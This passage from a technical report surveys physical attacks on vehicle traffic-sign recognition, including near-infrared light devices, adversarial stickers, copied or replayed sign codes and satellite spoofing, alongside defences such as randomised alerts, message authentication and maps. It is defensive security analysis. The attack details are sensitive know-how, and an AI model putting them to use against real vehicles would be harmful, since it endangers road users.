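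*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of a device that displays simple near-infrared shapes in front of a sign. The researchers tested 12 neural networks on a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign, at distances of 5 to 20 metres. The table shows the share of frames that two of the networks misread. Each range covers two shapes.

| Sign and network | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
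|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | 99.7–100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | 41–91% | 78–100% | 97–100% | 99–100% |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | 3–17% | 77–79% | 96–100% | 56–88% |
| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | 2–4% | 84–99.5% | 41–100% | 84–100% |

Kühr and colleagues used these two networks to choose the device's position, then showed the same images to the other ten. At 20 metres, eight of the ten misread every frame of the stop sign, although one of the eight also made mistakes with the light off. At 5 metres, most of them read the stop sign correctly. In five drives past the 30 km/h sign at no more than 10 km/h, seven networks misread between 23% and 98% of the frames.

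In one comparison, ResNet-50 misread the stop sign in every frame when the device showed a full circle from its chosen position 10 metres away. When the same circle was outside the regions the search had favoured, the network misread the sign in 5% of frames. A tester who had placed the device arbitrarily would have thought the network fairly safe at that distance.

A filter that blocks near-infrared light completely stopped the 2026 attack on the two networks that Kühr and colleagues tested, though it can make a camera perform worse in the dark. It would also prevent the vehicle from reading smart-code signs, because the camera reads the codes in near-infrared light. A vehicle could use a filtered camera for ordinary vision and an unfiltered one for reading codes, but the unfiltered camera would still be exposed to attack.

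Neither group tested its detection program against attackers who were trying to avoid it. Kühr and colleagues' program checks for a colour distortion that the light causes in a particular camera sensor. It caught between 55% and 99% of the attacks, depending on the conditions, with two false alarms in about 27,000 untouched images. Zimmer and colleagues' program counts the shapes in the image, because their attack patterns add many. It cut the attack's success rate to about 2% for a stationary camera and 25% for a moving one. But an attacker who knew about the shape count would look for patterns with fewer shapes.

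### Commercial vehicles

Laboratory results do not carry over directly to cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested vehicles from four of the best-selling brands in the United States, using stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs. The vehicles' software is secret, so they designed the stickers using publicly available networks.

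Of 30 combinations of vehicle, sign and attack, the attack had no effect in 28 and worked every time in two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The copied attacks worked about as well on the original networks as their inventors had reported, or better, so poor copying does not explain the difference.

This is partly because the vehicles remember signs. Once a vehicle has recognised a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has passed the sign. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the vehicle might recognise it. If the attack succeeds with probability s at each of n independent moments, it hides the sign with probability sⁿ. An attack that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of working 20 times in a row. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, some attacks with reported success rates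 of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the network.

Memory has the opposite effect if the attacker wants the vehicle to recognise a sign that is not there. One success is then enough, and the probability of at least one in n moments is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the chance of success at each moment. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 moments.

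The low success rate is only a lower bound on how vulnerable these vehicles are, because the stickers were not designed to fool them specifically. The original paper on one of the attacks that worked every time had reported a success rate below 20% on unfamiliar networks. Laboratory figures can therefore understate the danger to a particular vehicle as well as overstate it.

Repeated readings also affect the alert rule. A vehicle that reads a sign ten times and makes a new random draw for each reading would catch a three-symbol attack 89% of the time, compared with 20% for a single draw. But if natural errors also differ between readings, its false-alarm rate would rise from 0.7% to about 7%. A test should therefore cover a whole drive past the sign, and the designer must decide whether the vehicle draws once per reading or once per drive.

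### Testing the alert rule on printed codes

It is unclear whether anyone has tested the game-derived alert rule on printed codes. Sayin and colleagues evaluated their rule by calculation and simulation, and the physical experiments described above used ordinary signs.

The small game makes predictions that such a test could check. With alert probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, one draw per drive and an error rate of 0.01, the results should be:

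| Symbols the attacker changes | "Speed limit 45" with no alert | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 89% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 99% | 4.9 |

With about 400 separate drives past each altered sign, the testers could measure these percentages to within roughly four points. They should then look for attacks that the model leaves out. The game assumes that the attacker puts one fixed string on the sign and pays 1 for each symbol he changes. Near-infrared light could break both assumptions, because an attacker might switch it on only for certain vehicles, and changing five symbols with it might cost no more than changing three. If a full copy cost him only 1 in total, he would earn about 9 from it, above the limit of 5. The agency would then have to solve the game again with this attack included.

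## Checking the assumptions and adding other protections

In the hand-solved game, an attacker can gain at most 5 on average. This limit depends on assumptions about his costs, the natural errors, the attacks available to him, the randomness of the alerts, and the inspections that follow them. An agency can test each assumption by changing it and recalculating the limit.

### The attacker's costs

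In that game, a misread is worth 10 to the attacker and each changed symbol costs him 1. Suppose a symbol really costs him only ½. Under the same rule, with alert probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 at mismatch counts of 0, 1 and 2, the three attacks now earn

- three symbols: 10 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 6.5
- four symbols: 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7
- five symbols: 10 − 2.5 = 7.5

The limit rises from 5 to 7.5. More alerts at counts of 1 and 2 cannot lower it, because a full copy produces neither count. The rule is also stricter than necessary, because probabilities of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 would hold all three attacks to 7.5 with half the false alarms. If each symbol costs 2 instead, the rule is too lax. The attacker can then gain 2 from a three-symbol attack, but could gain nothing if the probabilities were 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

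Halving the cost is realistic because the attacker pays for a sticker once and it stays up. If it fools two vehicles, each misread costs him half as much. At a cost of s per symbol, the limit is 10 − 5s for each vehicle. As more vehicles pass, the cost is spread over more of them and the limit approaches 10, the full value of a misread. An agency should therefore divide the cost of a sticker by the number of vehicles likely to pass before somebody removes it.

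### Natural errors that come together

The game assumes that each symbol is wrong with the same known probability, independently of the others. Fog breaks this assumption by blurring all the symbols at once. Suppose one day in ten is foggy, and the error rate is 0.1 on foggy days and zero on other days. An agency that measures the average will find 0.01, as in the examples so far. But vehicles will fail to correctly read about one genuine sign in 390, instead of one in 30,000, and the share of genuine signs with a mismatch count of 2 will be 1.3% instead of 0.2%.

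This is a problem for a rule that treats a count of 2 as strong evidence of tampering. When natural errors also affect attacked signs, the best rule in the earlier example always alerts when the count is 2 and alerts one time in twenty when it is 1. Fog raises this rule's false alarm rate on genuine signs from 0.5% to about 1.5%. The limit on the attacker's gain still holds because fog also makes his sticker less reliable, so the mistake mainly leads to extra inspections.

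Solving the game again for each day's weather helps only to a limited extent. When Sayin and colleagues solved it for four error rates, false alarms for the example code rose from 0.01% at an error rate of 0.01 to 27% at 0.2. Part of that increase occurs because their model exaggerates the threat from the attacker.

### Attacks missing from the model

The sign game assumes one fixed string on the sign, so it does not cover the near-infrared device that Kühr and colleagues built. The device is a spinning arm of light-emitting diodes, and the attacker can change its pattern or switch it off remotely. An inspector who tests the code while the diodes are off will find nothing wrong with it but may notice the arm. The device works best at dawn or at night, because the camera's exposure must last at least one rotation.

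The diodes emit light at 860 nanometres. A code reader with a narrow 940-nanometre filter would probably block most of that light, but an attacker could switch to 940-nanometre diodes.

An attacker may gain more than the limit by using an attack that the model leaves out. A designer can look for such attacks by following the message from the printed film through the air, the camera and the software to the vehicle's decision, and asking at each point what an attacker could change.

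### Predictable alerts

Random alerts limit the attacker only if he cannot foresee them. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when part of a random choice leaks out. In one example, a defender has two guards for four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if the target has a guard and loses 2 if it does not. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 or loses 1. The best plan guards targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each. The defender's average result is then 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

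Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. If the defender always guards either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, the attacker then knows where both guards are. He strikes target 3 or 4 when target 1 is guarded and target 1 when it is not, and the defender loses 4/3 on average. A defender who expects the leak can reduce the average loss to 1/3 by always guarding target 1 and placing the other guard at random among the remaining targets. Watching target 1 then gives the attacker no useful information.

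A sign attacker who could predict each vehicle's draw, and change the string to suit, would gain in a similar way. In 80% of draws the vehicle ignores all mismatches, so he would change three symbols and earn 7. In the 10% of draws where it alerts only at a count of 2, he would change four and earn 6. In the other 10%, he would copy the whole codeword and earn 5. He would average 6.7, so the alerts would reduce his gain by 0.3 instead of 2.

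This could happen if every vehicle started its random-number generator from the time of day. A cryptographic generator with a secret starting value in each vehicle avoids the problem.

### Alerts that nobody follows up

An alert has no effect on an attacker unless somebody acts on it, and staff may stop acting on alerts if most are false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. Even if a detector catches every attack and gives a false alarm on only one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected the person in charge to start ignoring them soon.

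Road signs have the same problem. If one sign in 5,000 carries a three-symbol sticker, a million readings produce about 40 real alerts and 7,000 false ones, so only about one inspection in 175 finds an attack.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital whose record system produces more than 30,000 alerts on a working day, far more than its privacy staff can check. If staff check the most serious kinds of alert first, an employee who wants to snoop can choose a violation that triggers a different kind. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the order of checking as a strategy in a zero-sum Stackelberg game and randomise it.

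A road agency also has to decide which alerts to follow up. If it can inspect only half of them and chooses at random, the effective alert probabilities fall to 0.05 and 0.1, and a three-symbol attack earns the attacker 6. The agency does better by favouring alerts at a count of 2, which are rare on genuine signs. If it follows up about three-quarters of those and just under half of the alerts at a count of 1, it makes the same number of inspections and limits the attacker to about 5.5.

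The agency must also budget for decoding failures. In the game, an inspection follows every failure, but failures on genuine signs do not count as false alarms. At an error rate of 0.1, these failures occur in 2.2% of readings, which adds about a third to the 6% false-alarm rate that the alert rule causes.

### Many vehicles passing one sign

An altered sign goes undetected only if none of the vehicles that read it raises an alert. If each of n vehicles draws independently and alerts with probability a, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. The next table uses the rule with probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and an error rate of 0.01. It ignores natural errors on signs with three or four changed symbols.

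| Vehicles | Three symbols changed | Four symbols changed | Genuine sign or full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 7% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 30% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

On average, a three-symbol sticker fools four vehicles before the first alert, and a four-symbol one fools nine. A full copy fools about 140 before a natural error triggers the first alert.

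The last column also shows that on a road with 1,000 vehicles a day, nearly every genuine sign would produce an alert daily. Sayin and colleagues suggest that vehicles could share the burden of false alarms, which they compare to herd immunity, but they don't specify how. For example, vehicles could report their readings, and the agency could inspect a sign only if at least five of ten vehicles find a mismatch or cannot decode it. If natural errors are independent from one vehicle to the next, a genuine sign would trigger an inspection about three times in 10,000, and a sign with three or four changed symbols would almost always trigger one. A leaf that hides the same symbol from every vehicle would also trigger an inspection, but the inspector could remove it.

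Pooling reports does not help against a full copy.

### Authentication

An attacker can replace a whole codeword because the list of valid codewords is public. Authentication makes validity depend on a secret. With a message authentication code, the agency and the vehicles share a secret key. The agency uses the key and the message to calculate a few extra symbols, called a tag, and prints the tag with the message. The vehicle corrects any natural errors, calculates the tag for the message it read, and rejects the sign if the result differs from the printed tag.

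The idea goes back to *Codes Which Detect Deception* (Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, 1974), which describes an imaginary casino manager who under-reports the takings from the slot machines and keeps the difference. The owner fits each machine with a device that encrypts the day's total using a key the manager does not have.

*Authentication Theory/Coding Theory* (Simmons, 1985) analyses authentication as a zero-sum game. The opponent can either impersonate the sender by making up a message before seeing a genuine one, or intercept a genuine message and substitute another. The value of the game is the opponent's chance of success when both sides play as well as possible. As in the sign game, every successful deception is worth the same to the opponent.

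Both error correction and authentication add redundancy to a message, but Simmons points out that they use it in "diametrically opposite" ways. An error-correcting code keeps the most likely alterations close to the original codeword so the decoder can undo them. An authentication code spreads the opponent's best alterations as evenly as possible over all messages, so most altered messages are invalid.

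One of Simmons's examples can be recast with two signs, "stop" and "go", and four printed codes, A to D. The key determines whether "stop" is A or D and whether "go" is B or C, so there are four possible keys, all equally likely. An opponent who prints one of the codes without seeing a genuine sign has a one-in-two chance of choosing a valid one. If he sees a "stop" sign with code A, he knows that A is valid but still has to guess whether "go" is B or C.

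No scheme with so few messages and keys can do better. If S is the number of meanings, M the number of possible messages and K the number of keys, Simmons proved that

chance of deception ≥ S/M and chance of deception ≥ 1/√K.

The first bound holds because the opponent can always pick a message at random, and every key must make at least S of the M messages valid. The second holds because a genuine message reveals something about the key, so the key needs enough secret information to prevent both impersonation and substitution. According to *Authentication over Noisy Channels* (2008), using half of the key's information against each attack minimises the bound. In the example, both bounds equal 1/2.

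The running example has little room for a tag. If the agency uses one of the three message symbols for the tag, 64 signs remain and the chance of deception is at least 64/512, or one in eight. On the Michigan signs, using three of the six eight-bit message symbols for the tag lowers the bound to about one in 17 million, but the key must then be at least 48 bits long.

Existing hardware can help produce tags. In *Code-Based Message Authentication with Statistical Guarantees via Coordinate Selection and Masking*, Liu and Mahdavifar (2026) use a secret key to select positions in a codeword of an ordinary binary code and mask the bits there, which form the tag. Impersonation then succeeds with probability 1/256 for an 8-bit tag. When the scheme draws positions independently, substitution is equally hard if every non-zero codeword has as many 0s as 1s. But if some codeword has 1s in three-quarters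 of its positions, substitution can succeed with probability (3/4)⁸, or about 10%.

Each key in this scheme can authenticate only one message, so every sign needs its own key. Other codes can reuse a key a limited number of times. *Authentication and Secrecy Codes for Equiprobable Source Probability Distributions* (2009) gives Massey's lower bound of (S − i)/(M − i) on an opponent's chance of success after seeing i genuine messages under one key. Some codes achieve this bound up to a chosen number of observed messages, but an attacker can exceed that number by photographing more road signs.

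Digital signatures remove the need to keep secret keys in every vehicle. According to *Digital Signatures* (2024), from the American standards agency NIST, a signature assures that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has changed it since. Simmons's bounds apply even to an opponent with unlimited computing power, but a signature is secure only as long as forging one takes too much computation.

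Signatures were already too long for the Michigan code, and those designed to resist future quantum computers are longer. The shortest signature under the two standards NIST announced for them in August 2024 takes 2,420 bytes, about 400 times the size of the whole Michigan message. A sign could instead carry a short reference to a signed record that the vehicle downloads in advance, but the vehicle would then depend on an up-to-date database.

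### Copied, moved and covered signs

Even with authentication, a vehicle will accept a genuine speed-limit code that an attacker has copied onto a stop sign. Liu and Mahdavifar exclude this case from their definition of substitution because a receiver always accepts an unchanged genuine message.

Hu, Perrig and Johnson, in *Packet Leashes*, studied the same weakness in wireless networks. In what they call a wormhole attack, an attacker records a message in one place and replays it in another. The attacker needs no cryptographic keys, and encryption and authentication do not stop the attack. It also works on cars that unlock when their key is nearby, because an attacker can relay messages between the car and a distant key.

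Moving a genuine sign has the same effect as copying its code. Covering a sign is even simpler, because the vehicle then has no message to check and may not detect that one is missing.

A stolen private key is worse than any of these. The definition of a secure signature in *Trust but Verify* (2021) applies only while the signing key is secret. A thief could sign any message, and every vehicle would accept it until the agency replaced the public key and reprinted the signs that used the old key pair. Using a separate key for each district would limit the damage, but vehicles would have to store more public keys and keep them current.

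### Tying a sign to its place and date

Hu and colleagues' remedy is a packet leash, information in a message that limits how far it may travel. A geographical leash contains the sender's location and the time of sending. If clocks differ by at most Δ, location errors add up to at most δ and nobody moves faster than v, then the receiver knows that

distance to sender ≤ distance between stated locations + 2v × (travel time + Δ) + δ.

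A road sign does not move, so a vehicle can compare the sign's stated location with its own location when it takes the picture. If the vehicle reads signs from up to 100 metres away and its position may be wrong by 10 metres, it has to accept any sign whose stated location is within 110 metres. A copy of a sign from the next junction might still pass this check. Adding the road and direction of travel to the message would rule out some of these copies.

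Specifying a point on Earth to within about ten metres takes about 43 bits, nearly the whole Michigan message. The agency can save this space by using the location to calculate the tag but not printing the location. The vehicle then checks the tag against its own location and those nearby. If locations are recorded as squares 100 metres across, it might test nine of them, which makes a forged tag up to nine times as likely to pass.

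Vehicles usually get their position from satellite signals, which an attacker can also imitate. Europe's Galileo system authenticates its navigation messages, but *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes ways to deceive receivers by manipulating their clocks and replaying recorded signals. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that authenticating the messages leaves a gap because an attacker can alter the signal's timing, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite, without changing the message. A second Galileo service is designed to authenticate the ranging code as well. For now, an attacker facing location checks needs radio equipment as well as a sticker, but copying is still possible.

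An expiry date limits how long a copied or stolen code remains useful, but genuine codes must then be replaced before they expire. Shorter limits need an active transmitter, because a printed film cannot add a new time at each reading. Hu and colleagues' temporal leash stamps each message with the time it was sent and relies on no signal travelling faster than light. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so the sender's and receiver's clocks have to agree to within a few microseconds or less.

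### Maps and second sensors

A map that records where signs stand can reveal a replaced, copied, moved or covered sign even if the code is perfect, but the map has to be current. If 1% of signs have changed since the last update, the vehicle will find a mismatch at 1% of genuine signs, more than the 0.7% that the alert rule flags. Maps are least reliable where signs are temporary, as in the Michigan work zone, and machine-readable signs are most useful in those same places.

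Sayin and colleagues suggest combining smart codes with ordinary sign recognition so that the vehicle can compare the two. The comparison produces a false alarm whenever either source is wrong about a genuine sign, so a camera that misreads 2% of genuine signs would cause false alarms on at least about 2% of them. The comparison also fails if the attacker can fool both sources, for example by putting stickers on both the visible sign and the code.

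Other vehicles are another possible source. In *Hermes Seal* (2026), a proposal for sharing data between vehicles, a car broadcasts a stop sign's location to those behind it. The proposal adds a four-byte label to each kind of message so that an attacker cannot reuse a message from one application in another. The label identifies a message's purpose but not its location. A report also helps only if the car that sent it did not rely on the same altered code.

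The vehicle still needs a rule for disagreements. Obeying the stricter sign prevents it from driving through a junction where it should stop, but lets an attacker stop traffic with a false "stop" code. This is reasonable only if a needless stop does much less harm than a missed one, which may not be true on a motorway.

### The protections compared

The table uses the running example with an error rate of 0.01. Small designed changes affect up to four symbols. In full replacement, the attacker composes his own valid codeword. In copying, he reuses the complete code of a genuine sign, including any tag or signature.

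| Protection | Random errors | Small designed changes | Full replacement | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Corrects up to two symbols | Corrects up to two symbols; three can cause a misread | No protection | No protection |
| Rejecting every mismatch | Leaves 6.8% of genuine signs unread | Prevents misreads, but the sign is unreadable | No protection | No protection |
| Randomised alerts | False alarms on 0.7% of genuine signs | Flags 10–20% of readings with three or four changes, but does not prevent misreads | No more alerts than for a genuine sign | No more alerts than for a genuine sign |
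| Authentication | Needs error correction first | Rejects a misread unless the tag happens to be valid | Attacker has to guess a tag, forge a signature or steal a key | No protection unless tied to a place |
| Second source | Can reveal a misread, but adds its own errors | Reveals a misread if the source is right | Reveals it if the source is right | Reveals it if the source is right |
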